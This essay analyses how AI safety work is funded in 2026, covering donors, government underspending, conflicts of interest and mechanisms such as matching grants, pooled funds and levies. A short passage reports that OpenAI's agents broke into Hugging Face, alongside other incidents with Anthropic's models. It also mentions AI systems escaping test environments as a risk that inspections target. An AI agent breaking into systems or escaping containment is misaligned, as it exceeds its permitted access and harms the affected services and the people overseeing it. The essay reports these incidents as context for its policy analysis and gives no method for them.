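Two funds that accepted money from small donors decided to close in 2026, but there is little evidence that billionaires were driving small donors out. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, businesses and policy-related work. EA Funds, which ran it, opened a replacement because it expected a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and thought the field had too few organizations to use it. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that the organization has removed the other fund, Longview's, from its donation platform.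 Small donors have lost two familiar places to give, but the closures don't show that they wanted to give less.

The prediction that a few rich donors pay most of the cost still fits best. Coefficient's share of the total will probably fall from about 72 percent in 2025 to 63 percent in 2026, but the field will still depend heavily on one funder. The prediction that donors cut back when others give will face a much larger test in 2027, when many Anthropic employees become free to donate their shares. If they give heavily to AI safety and Coefficient then moves its money to other causes, crowding out will be a more serious problem than the 2026 figures suggest.

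## Why governments fall short

A government can overcome the free riding that limits donors, because it can make everyone contribute. A tax of 10 cents on each of 10 million people would pay for a $1 million round of safety tests that is worth 20 cents to each of them. Yet governments spend much less on AI safety than donors do.

Politicians can raise money through taxes but may have little reason to spend it on AI safety. Voters may not reward them for preventing a disaster, and most of the people they protect may live abroad. Even a government that wants to spend more must overcome opposition from those who prefer other uses of the money, and must find people who can do the work.

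### What voters reward

The best evidence on voters comes from natural disasters, which are common enough to allow comparisons between places and years. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined the results of US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in nearly all 3,141 counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defenses and planning for earthquakes.

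Counties differ in many ways that affect their votes, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time. They allowed for national swings, recent damage and the previous vote for the president's party. In effect, they asked whether that party did unusually well where the government had spent unusually large sums in the three years before the election.

Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

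This indifference was expensive because preparedness worked. When spending on it over two election cycles rose by 1 percent, damage in the next cycle fell by about 0.105 percent. Healy and Malhotra calculated the return as follows:

1. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so a fall of 0.105 percent saved about $49.4 million.
2. Preparedness spending over the two earlier cycles averaged $670 million, so 1 percent of it was $6.7 million.
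3. Dividing the saving by the cost gives $7.37 for each extra dollar within a single cycle.
4. The protection lasts longer than one cycle but wears out. With depreciation of 6 percent a year and interest of 4 percent, all future savings are worth about $15 today.

The government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief from 1985 to 2004, and only $195 million a year on preparedness. The $15 return is an average for projects the government chose to fund, and the next project would probably have returned less. But the gap is so wide that the government very likely spent too little on preparedness.

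Healy and Malhotra also tested several explanations for how people voted. They found that relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it served shared purposes such as clearing debris. Voters' short memories explained little, because spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. These results are discouraging for AI safety, because spending on it doesn't pay voters directly.

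### Whether voters dislike prevention or don't notice it

The main challenge to this account comes from *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024). In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent said the government should put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent chose relief. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent, found similar priorities.

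Participants also judged imaginary governors running for re-election. They read that any extra spending had required higher taxes and cuts to other programs. Even so, a governor who spent more on prevention gained 3.3 times as much support as one who spent more on relief.

People may support a policy in a survey and then vote against paying for it, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 general election referendums between 1990 and 2022 that state legislatures had called solely on disaster prevention. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of such referendums on all subjects. The sample is small, and legislatures may have waited for a disaster before calling a referendum.

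Both studies can be right, because everyone in the survey learned which governor had paid for prevention, whereas few voters in a real election know who paid for a levee that held. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not rule out this explanation. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Politicians who make that mistake will spend less on prevention and say less about what they do spend.

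Other research supports the view that information matters more than experience. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that people who had lived through a disaster were no more supportive of preparedness than anyone else. Support changed when the researchers varied the information they gave people about the cost and effectiveness of protection. In France, mayors were less likely to win re-election after a natural disaster between 2008 and 2020, but voters did not reward those who had adopted prevention plans.

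One American program suggests governments can make prevention visible. In the late 1990s, Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. From 1996 to 2000, the change in the vote for the president's party was 1.9 points more favorable in their counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this evidence only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

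Testing AI models is even harder for voters to see than building a levee. If a government tester finds a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it before release, there is no incident to report. The US center has also stopped publishing its test results, so voters have little to reward even when its work succeeds.

### Leaving the cost to other countries

A national government cannot tax foreigners who benefit from its spending. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser model the consequences for two imaginary military allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis has more to protect, so it buys more defense. This gives Little Atlantis more protection than it would have bought alone, and in the simplest version of the model it spends nothing. Total spending is still too low, because Big Atlantis ignores what further defense would be worth to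 its ally.

The model fitted NATO fairly well. Among the 14 members with armed forces in 1964, larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defense, with a rank correlation of 0.49 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The United States spent 9.0 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Portugal, one of the smallest economies, spent 7.7 percent, but it was also fighting an independence movement in Angola. Military spending that serves a country's own purposes can also strengthen the alliance, so national benefits reduce the shortfall. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler, 1993) surveys later versions of the theory that include these benefits.

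The same reasoning applies to an AI safety project that costs $1 billion. The table shows what the project would be worth to two countries and to the world if it lowered the chance of human extinction by different amounts. The table uses a value of $10 million for every life, which overstates what people in poorer countries could pay.

| Fall in the chance of extinction | Worth to the UK | Worth to the US | Worth to the world | Who would pay $1bn alone? |
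|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 | $1.4bn | $6.8bn | $160bn | Either country |
| 1 in 2 million | $0.35bn | $1.7bn | $40bn | Only the US |
| 1 in 10 million | $0.07bn | $0.34bn | $8bn | Neither |

In the first row, either government would gain by paying for the project alone, though each might wait for the other to do so. In the last row, the project's benefit to the world is eight times its cost, but neither government would fund it.

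Scott Barrett explains in Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* that some global goods need no treaty. If a massive asteroid were going to hit the Earth in 25 years, a single country would find it worthwhile to pay to deflect it. Weakest-link goods, such as smallpox eradication, need every country to take part. A stable climate is harder still to achieve, because each country can gain by letting others cut their emissions.

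One country can do some AI safety work, such as inventing a better test, for everyone. The United States has the most to gain from paying for it. But its testing center gets up to $10 million a year, while Britain, with an economy about an eighth as large, spends about $80 million on its institute. Even if all the AI research and measurement money at the center's parent agency counted as safety spending, Britain would still spend more than ten times as large a share of its national income as the United States.

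Free riding between states therefore cannot explain why the American budget is so small. The theory explains more if it includes private money, since American donors pay for much of the work that other countries use. Britain's spending also brings it benefits of its own, such as early access to unreleased models and influence over the companies that build them. Britain has no leading AI developer comparable in size to those companies, so without its institute it might have neither.

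### From money to a working institute

Spending on AI safety is hard for a finance ministry to assess because there is no record of AI catastrophes, and an official who proposes AI tests cannot say how much they would lower the risk. A flood wall may get funded instead, even if its expected benefit is smaller, because the ministry can check the estimate against past floods.

Elections add pressure for quick results. Members of the US House of Representatives face voters every two years, and people not yet born cannot vote. But longer terms might not help much on their own. Healy and Malhotra found that even preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term won no votes.

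A government that finds the money must still compete with AI companies for staff. In 2025 the US government's general pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 a year, while AI companies advertised research jobs at two or three times as much, not counting shares. At the government maximum, the center's entire $10 million would pay about 50 people for a year and leave nothing for computing power.

Governments can compete for technical staff to some extent. Britain's institute has recruited more than 100, although in 2025 it advertised salaries of no more than about £145,000. Researchers may accept less money to test unreleased models and advise ministers on them. They also need confidence that the institute will still exist in a few years and can pay for large experiments. A budget planned to 2030 helps give them that confidence.

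The American center has been much less stable. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Chris Fall's departure in July left the center without a permanent head. A Federal News Network opinion article, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), argued that the government must start rebuilding its own expertise now. Higher pay would help with recruitment, but good researchers may still avoid an office whose leaders and purpose keep changing.

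Governments are also slow to hire outside experts. An agency usually has to write a specification, invite bids and compare them before work can begin. If that takes nine months, the contract may specify tests for models that developers have already replaced. A foundation can fund the same work after a few conversations. Governments can avoid some of the delay by employing permanent staff, as Britain has done, but their ability to hire again depends on pay.

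### Lobbying, rivalry and disagreement

Lobbying is easier for a few companies with billions of dollars at stake than for millions of people who would each gain a little safety. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to back candidates who favor light regulation. That sum would fund the US center for ten years at its current budget.

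Lobbying is a more plausible cause of weak rules than of small testing budgets. OpenAI and other companies have asked policymakers to give the center more money. They may prefer a well-funded agency that tests models under voluntary agreements over a law that can stop a release. Lobbying can still hold down budgets indirectly, because an agency with few legal duties has a weaker case for a large staff.

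Competition with China encourages governments to spend on AI capabilities rather than safety. In July 2026 the White House promised $5 billion to promote AI in science, even though total federal research funding was due to fall the next year (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money supports the Genesis Mission, which aims for American dominance in AI. The $5 billion is 500 times the center's annual budget, though it may be spread over several years.

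Rivalry can also increase safety spending. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that allies who distrust each other may keep larger forces, which strengthens the alliance. Similarly, a government that fears Chinese AI has its own reasons to test Chinese models and protect American ones from theft. But it will probably keep more of the results secret, so other countries will benefit less than they would from open research.

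Politicians disagree about the danger, which makes it harder to build a lasting majority for any budget. Some worry most about losing control of AI, others about cyberattacks or jobs, and some think the warnings are exaggerated. A program that suits one group may look wasteful to the next administration. The American center has dropped "safety" from its name, and its future priorities are hard to predict.

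### The case for small budgets

Low public spending on AI safety may reflect reasonable doubt about its value. Nobody has shown how much this spending lowers the risk of extinction, and Jones's baseline assumptions justify none of it when every year's cost is counted. A minister who accepts those assumptions and must also fund other needs, such as hospitals, can defend a small budget.

This argument is weaker for a testing center than for a vast research program. At the official American value of a life, spending $10 million is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 340 million. Tests also help settle how large the danger is, so a government that doubts the warnings has reason to pay for evidence that could prove them wrong, even if it would pay for little else.

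A government with a small safety budget can also provide strong protection if it makes companies pay for safety work. Suppose a law requires ten developers each to spend $20 million a year on outside tests, and the government spends $20 million a year on 100 officials to check the results. The law produces $220 million of safety work a year, but a comparison of public spending would count only $20 million of it. This argument applies better to the European Union, whose AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess severe risks, than to the United States, where the administration has relied on a voluntary pact. Even with a legal requirement, officials need enough expertise to recognize a poor test.

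Critics of public programs can also point to money that governments have spent badly. Healy and Malhotra found that counties received 1.8 percent more disaster relief for each additional percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party at the previous election. They also suggest that voters' fears after the September 11 attacks may have led to excessive spending on airline security. A visible AI incident could likewise lead governments to fund whatever looks like a response, whether or not it reduces the largest risks.

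Governments may also use safety programs for other ends. According to Kovac, the Trump administration has proposed letting political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which research receives federal grants. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that too few proposals were groundbreaking and that awards would still be based on merit. Thousands of scientists objected. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes the AI testing center as independent, but its officials have recently had to report informally to a White House office.

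These are good reasons to attach conditions to public money, but weaker reasons to keep the American center at $10 million, because hardly anyone in Washington defends that figure. Kratsios has supported more resources, as have the science committee's senior Democrat and Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the bill to put the center into law. If the budget reflected a considered judgment that the risks were small, some of them would presumably have said so.

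### Testing the explanations against 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hürriyet Daily News reported that further incidents, including some with Anthropic's models, put pressure on governments to act. In October, Britain promised its institute extra money, which would raise the institute's annual budget by at least half if spread over four years or less.

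The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Obernolte told a US House hearing that the attack underlined the urgency of the center's work, FedScoop reported. In August another member of Congress, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing AI models to a major bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The center's allocation was still $10 million in November.

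Britain's increase fits the idea that governments spend on prevention once a danger becomes visible, but visibility was not enough in the United States, where the attack was at least as visible and involved an American company. If free riding were the cause, we would expect the smaller country to hold back, but the larger one did. Doubt about the risk does not explain the difference well either, because both governments saw the same incidents and influential Americans wanted to spend more.

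Differences in how the two governments work explain more. A British chancellor with a majority in Parliament can add money in a single Budget, and the institute already had staff who could use it. An American increase needs an appropriation from Congress, which had not passed one by early November. The center also had no permanent head to argue for its budget. The administration's priorities probably mattered too, since it found $5 billion for AI in science in the same month as the attack.

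Comparing two countries over one year is a weak test. Britain had paid for a large institute since 2023, long before these incidents, so the incidents explain its latest increase but not its earlier lead. Congress may also just be slower, so the American response could still come.

The British response may not last, either. Interest in Britain's institute could fade before its funding plans end in 2030, as interest in flood protection did in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. In late 2006, the year after the storm, 30 percent of the city's residents put repairing the levees and other flood defenses among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed, so the true fall was probably smaller.

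## Deciding who should pay for what

Donors, governments and AI companies all have reasons to spend too little on AI safety, and each is poorly suited to some of the work. A foundation can approve a grant within days, while a government may need months to approve even a small research grant. But a government can legally require a company to hand over a model for testing, which a foundation can't do.

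### Criteria for matching work to payers

| Criterion | Where it matters most | Who usually has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | New dangers, people ready to start now | Donors |
| Tolerance of failure | Ideas that probably won't work | Donors |
| Scale | Programs that cost billions | Governments |
| Duration | Institutions that take years to build | Governments, or a donor who gives an endowment |
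| Legal power to inspect | Checks that a company might refuse | Governments |
| Democratic authority | Rules that bind everyone | Governments |
| Independence from those being judged | Testing, advice to lawmakers | Neither |

Philanthropic funders award grants much faster than government does. BlueDot Impact decides on its small grants in about five days, and Coefficient Giving aims to answer applicants to its training and events programs within three months, according to Manifund. The Alignment Project, a research fund the British government runs with private backers, opened in July 2025 and announced its first grants seven months later.

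Public agencies find failure harder to accept because auditors and opposition politicians look for money that produced nothing. One exception is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which Britain set up to fund research that is likely to fail but would be very valuable if it worked.

Democratic authority matters when AI safety work leads to rules that people must obey. A donor can pay for a study of how strict a testing law should be, but the donor is unelected and lacks the authority to decide.

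### Reich's case for and against foundations

In *Just Giving* (2018), the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich asks what foundations are good for and takes the case against them seriously. A foundation that serves people badly doesn't lose sales as a company would, and it can't be voted out like a politician. Its applicants have good reason to keep their criticisms to themselves. The donor chooses the foundation's purpose, and American law lets it pursue that purpose forever.

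Taxpayers also help pay for private donations to AI safety. An American in the top tax bracket can save about $35 in federal income tax by giving $100 to charity. Manifund's 2026 figures for AI safety funders total about $1.85 billion. If donors gave that much and could deduct all of it at that rate, the US Treasury would lose about $650 million. On the more cautious estimate of $900 million, it would lose about $315 million, which is still more than the high estimate of direct government spending on AI safety. The real loss is probably much smaller, because some donors live abroad, the law limits yearly deductions, and some of the money entered foundations long ago.

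Reich nevertheless defends foundations as a way for a democracy to make discoveries. Companies avoid projects that will never earn a profit, and politicians avoid projects that may fail in public or take longer than one term. A foundation faces neither pressure, so it can run long and risky experiments. If one succeeds, the government can adopt it and pay for it from taxes, which leaves the final decision to voters.

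Andrew Carnegie's libraries are an early example of a donor passing running costs on to local government. He paid for nearly 1,700 library buildings in the United States. Each town had to provide the land and promise to spend a tenth of the building's cost every year on running the library.

Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving made a similar argument when Smith interviewed him. He thought philanthropy suited causes that had a strong ethical case but that most people would not vote for and no market would support. He also expected that some of the specialists whom donors now fund could later work for regulators.

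Reich's point about long horizons fits AI safety poorly, because donors in this field could commit for longer than governments but mostly haven't. Coefficient promised BlueDot funding for three years and Redwood Research for two, while the British government has planned its AI Security Institute's budget for four.

Governments may also choose not to use what donors fund. Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticized effective altruism, the movement many AI safety donors come from. Officials who distrust the donors may reject a good test because of who paid to develop it.

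A decision by the Survival and Flourishing Fund illustrates the power that worries Reich. In October 2026, three days after publishing its grant recommendations, the fund withdrew one because it objected to the researcher's public statements. The researcher had already received an earlier, faster grant but will not get the rest. Private donors may do this for almost any reason, whereas a public agency normally has to follow published rules, and applicants can challenge its decisions in court.

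### An unproven research idea

A new idea needs a funder who can decide quickly and tolerate failure. Suppose 20 ideas each have a 5 percent chance of working and cost $500,000 to try. Funding all of them would cost $10 million and give a 64 percent chance of at least one success. A donor may think that a good bet, but a minister would have to explain at least 19 failures in most cases, and more than a third of the time all 20 ideas would fail.

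Donors can limit their losses by paying in stages. *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, limits the first stage to $2 million and the second to $20 million. If a founder's idea fails early, the donor has spent a small part of what a full program would cost.

A donor can avoid the risk by rewarding work that has already succeeded. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, had paid $75,000 in such prizes by the end of September 2026. But a researcher without savings can't work unpaid in the hope of winning a prize.

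Governments can fund unproven ideas too, if experts choose them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the Alignment Project selected its grantees. The project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. Fewer than 8 percent of applicants received money. One of the 60 grants supports "Scientist AI", a design by the nonprofit LawZero in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

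That process probably finds better-developed proposals than a five-day review, but it is too slow and costly for a $3,000 experiment. Donors are therefore better suited to fund small, odd ideas first, and public money makes more sense once an idea needs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### Testing models before release

Legal power and independence matter more than speed in model testing. A company may invite a tester, then withdraw access if the results are embarrassing.

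In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. In response, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued that METR had too few staff, was too close to the company, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of those employees.

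The lack of authority is the hardest of these problems to fix with donations. Grants could pay for more staff and separate offices, but they can't give METR the legal powers of a bank supervisor. A nonprofit can still learn a great deal without those powers, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI had agreed to that investigation.

Governments should therefore pay for the tests that decide whether a company has met a legal requirement, or make the companies pay for them. Donors are better placed to fund people inventing new tests and to pay a separate group to repeat some official ones. Repeating a test is most useful when the official tester has a reason to please the company or the minister.

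### Training policy staff

Donors can train people faster than governments, and a legislature with no AI specialists will depend on lobbyists for technical advice. But someone whose salary is paid by a donor may favor the donor's views when drafting a law, even if the donor gives no instructions.

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. That December, it reported that companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were helping to pay for a separate group of AI fellows in Senate offices. Both programs gave offices expertise they lacked. They also let funders with a stake in AI policy influence who advised lawmakers, although the offices chose which fellows to accept.

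The conflict of interest is much weaker if donors pay for courses and governments pay people once they start working on rules. If an office has no budget for a specialist and relies on a fellow paid by a donor, it could publish who pays the fellow and keep the fellow away from decisions that affect the donor. That restriction would be hard to apply to fellows paid by Coefficient, because nearly any AI law affects some of the groups it funds.

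### A long-running laboratory

A laboratory that studies AI systems for decades needs reliable funding more than a fast decision. If it costs $40 million a year and can spend 4 percent of its endowment annually, a donor would have to give $1 billion to fund it. The laboratory would then not depend on elections or on the donor's later opinions.

The fund may not need to last forever. Supporting the same laboratory for only ten years would take about $325 million if the unspent money earned 4 percent a year. This makes sense for a donor who thinks the next decade is the most dangerous, but the staff would know from the start that their jobs would end.

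Governments can afford such a laboratory more easily, and several can share the cost. Member states have funded CERN, the European physics laboratory, since 1954 through contributions based on national income. An AI laboratory could copy Carnegie's arrangement, with donors paying for the buildings and first researchers while governments commit to the annual costs. The agreement should settle those costs before construction begins, since a minister has little reason to commit to them once the donor has paid.

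### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Much of the money for checking AI companies comes from people who have invested in them. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor to Coefficient, was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and attended its board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Jaan Tallinn, who created the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The shares are now worth billions of dollars. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check what it funds or whether its plans depend on the share price.

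Moskovitz has also said that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down, even though that would probably lower the value of those shares. Some grantees may still feel less free than he does to criticize a company in which a major donor once invested.

The new corporate foundations have closer ties to AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI resilience team. Anthropic's fund for donated shares is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic says this structure allows more flexible forms of giving, but it also lets the company control the choice of grants. A group that depends on either funder would be a poor choice to judge the models of the company tied to it.

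Donors whose wealth comes from AI are not a single bloc. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. Some employees who became rich from Anthropic shares may fund the company's critics. But Pirate Wires expects many of these new donors to rely on a few advisers, including Coefficient and Longview Philanthropy, so their grants may still be quite similar.

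In October 2026, Coefficient adopted a policy of giving its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity. It hands the shares over immediately, so neither it nor Good Ventures will normally profit if the companies do well. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the purpose is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work credibly independent.

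This solves a narrow problem well, because a malaria charity has no role in AI policy and can hold the shares without a similar conflict. But the policy allows exceptions and does not cover what individual donors own. Coefficient also wants the companies it backs to succeed, because their failure would reflect badly on its judgment.

Astralis Foundation has a stricter rule against taking money from major AI companies and their employees. It also refuses government money, and no single donor dominates it. If every funder had the same rule, AI safety would be more independent but would lose what may soon be its largest source of new money.

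### When AI shares fall

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is starting to depend on the value of the companies being scrutinized. A fund that held $10 billion in AI shares and gave away 5 percent of its value each year would give $500 million in annual grants. If the shares lost half their value, its grants would fall to $250 million, and the groups it supports might have to dismiss researchers who took years to train.

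A serious AI accident could cause the fall in share prices just when it would make safety work more urgent. The field has already lost a large donor suddenly, when FTX collapsed in 2022.

A funder may still have reason to keep some AI shares. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran pointed out in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* that a foundation may want to own shares in the industry whose harms it fights, because it will then have more money when that industry grows and does more harm. Rapid AI progress could likewise raise share prices and the need for safety work at the same time. Owning AI shares helps a fund keep up with that need during a boom, but exposes it to larger losses if an accident causes a crash.

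Donors can prepare for both by selling part of their shares early and keeping two or three years of promised grants in cash or government bonds. They will give up some profit if prices keep rising, but a research group with long leases and permanent staff would probably prefer the smaller, more certain sum.

### Sacks's charge of a funded campaign

David Sacks claimed that wealthy donors had manufactured distrust of AI, which goes further than a complaint about conflicts of interest. In November 2025 he called them and the groups they fund a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks compared polls in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Sacks took the gap as evidence that "propaganda money" had changed the American debate.

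Sacks was right that the money is concentrated, since Coefficient provides most of it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research he cited, called the result a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one.

The polls are much weaker evidence. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 gave the same figures for China and the United States, but also found that only 40 percent of Canadians and 36 percent of people in the Netherlands thought the benefits were greater. American donors spent far less on persuading people in those countries. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasize.

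Open Philanthropy replied that it saw enormous potential in AI as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work. Adelstein added that a warning does not become false because rich people agree with it. He is right, but that leaves open whether rich people should have so much influence over which warnings lawmakers hear. Donors may have had little effect on public opinion but a large one on policy, where a few well-funded specialists can matter more.

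Sacks had financial interests of his own. Gizmodo (2025) summarized a New York Times report that he held more than 430 investments in cryptocurrency and AI companies while advising the government on both. Gizmodo also said he had tried to discredit the story. These investments are a reason to require the same disclosure from officials, companies and donors, but they don't prove his charge wrong, just as Moskovitz's wealth doesn't prove the warnings about AI wrong.

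### Political direction of public testers

Government money creates its own conflicts of interest. A minister who wants AI investment may prefer not to publish a damaging test result, especially about a company that has just promised to build data centers. Officials at the US testing center have recently had to report informally to a White House office, which makes it easier to pressure them to withhold results. In Britain, the department that runs the AI Security Institute also set up a unit to support British AI companies.

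Some public bodies have legal protection from this kind of interference. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility publishes economic forecasts that the Treasury cannot rewrite. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes separately from the agency that regulates airlines, and its members serve fixed terms. This protection has limits. President Trump removed a member of the board in May 2025.

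An AI testing body could have a similar duty to publish. The duty would need an exception for details that help attackers, and ministers could abuse that exception. One remedy is to let a small panel outside the department decide what to withhold, and to require the body to publish at least how many models it tested and how many had serious faults.

Donors can make political interference easier to detect, though they can't prevent it. If a group they fund repeats some of the tests and gets worse results, the official tester will have to explain the difference. But the group needs access to the model, which again requires a law or the company's consent.

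### Matching grants

Donors and governments can also combine their money. The simplest method is a matching grant, in which a funder adds a fixed sum for every dollar that others give. With a one-for-one match, a project receives $2 for every $1 a donor gives, so supporting it costs the donor half as much.

Lowering the price of giving with a match does not always attract larger gifts. In the earlier example, one rich donor had 10 units of wealth and gave 5 to a public good. A one-for-one match would raise the total to 10 but leave the donor's gift at 5. The economists Dean Karlan and John List tested real matches in 2007 by sending letters to more than 50,000 past supporters of an American nonprofit. Offering a match raised donations per letter by 19 percent, but offering $3 for every $1 worked no better than offering $1.

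Tallinn is using matching funds to encourage AI companies to inspect one another. He has promised at least $5 million for a prize that rewards pre-release inspections for security risks, such as AI systems escaping from test environments. He will add $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million. If they give $10 million, the prize will reach $20 million.

Donation matches often mislead donors. If the matching funder would have given the money anyway, the match hasn't doubled anyone's gift. A match can also draw donations away from a better project that has no match, so the total for the field may hardly change. Funders can reduce this problem by saying what they will do with any matching money left unclaimed.

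### The UK's Alignment Project

Britain's Alignment Project pools money from governments, companies and foundations in a fund instead of matching it, and the AI Security Institute organizes the selection of projects. When the project launched, the UK government offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from Amazon, and venture capital investment in companies working on alignment.

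The fund began with over £15 million and grew to over £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first 60 projects are in eight countries. If they share about £27 million, the average award is around £450,000.

Pooling money from several backers lets researchers apply once instead of to each backer separately, and the backers can share one strong group of reviewers. It also weakens the link between a company and a grantee. A researcher whose project shows that OpenAI's methods are unsafe has less reason to fear losing the grant if OpenAI provides only about a fifth of the fund and a public institute selects the grantees.

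The institute itself may face more pressure, because it tests models from companies that help fund its grants. It could reduce that pressure by asking backers to commit money for several years at a time, which would make it harder for a company to withdraw after a poor test result.

The other weakness is that a pool can lapse when nobody is responsible for renewing it. In February the government said a second round would open in the summer of 2026. A later notice on the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said applications were closed and a similar program was unlikely that year, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gave no reason. Backers can free ride here too, by waiting for others to renew first.

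### Gifts of computing power

Academic researchers often have too little computing power, which AI companies can give more easily than cash. NVIDIA has pledged $250 million worth over five years to support leading academic laboratories in Britain, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026).

Researchers will receive NVIDIA's $250 million pledge as computing capacity rather than grants. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that British cloud companies will provide the capacity. When NVIDIA announced the gift, it had not said how the laboratories would share it, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026).

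Projects need staff to use donated computing power. If a typical project spends as much on staff as on computing, using $50 million of capacity a year requires another $50 million a year in cash for staff. Without that money, some of the donated capacity could go unused.

The donor also gains customers. Researchers who write their software for NVIDIA's chips may keep buying them and may hesitate to study whether governments should restrict chip sales. A gift from the foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, has a similar problem. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Huang Foundation Donates $108M CoreWeave Compute for AI Research* reports that the computing comes from CoreWeave, which had received a $2 billion investment from NVIDIA earlier in the year.

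These gifts are still worth accepting for experiments that universities could not otherwise afford. They would be better if an independent panel allocated the computing capacity and researchers could exchange part of it for salaries or a competitor's chips.

### Levies on AI developers

A levy requires companies to contribute, so no developer can gain by leaving the cost to its competitors. A law sets the fee and specifies who must pay it, and a public body spends the money on testing or research.

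A levy of 0.1 percent on the $376 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent on capital investment in 2025 would raise $376 million a year, about 37 times the US testing center's budget. Capital investment is a crude base, though, because a levy on it would cover warehouses and miss AI developers that rent their computers.

Who pays a fee depends partly on what the fee is based on. The European Union charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income. A fee capped this way would collect nothing from an AI developer that makes a loss. A fee based on revenue would collect something but might miss a powerful model that a company uses only internally. A fee based on computing power would cover such a model, though it would also tax large safety experiments unless the law exempted them.

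Other industries already pay for their own supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is funded by the firms it regulates. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration to review their products. The fees helped the agency hire reviewers and reach decisions sooner. But every five years, before Congress renews the fees, the agency negotiates performance targets with the industry, and companies may gain influence in those negotiations.

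An AI levy would be safer if the law fixed the formula and the companies had no part in setting the testing body's budget. The legislature should also reserve the money for that body, because a finance ministry may otherwise keep the revenue and cut its own contribution, a form of crowding out.

### Dominant assurance contracts

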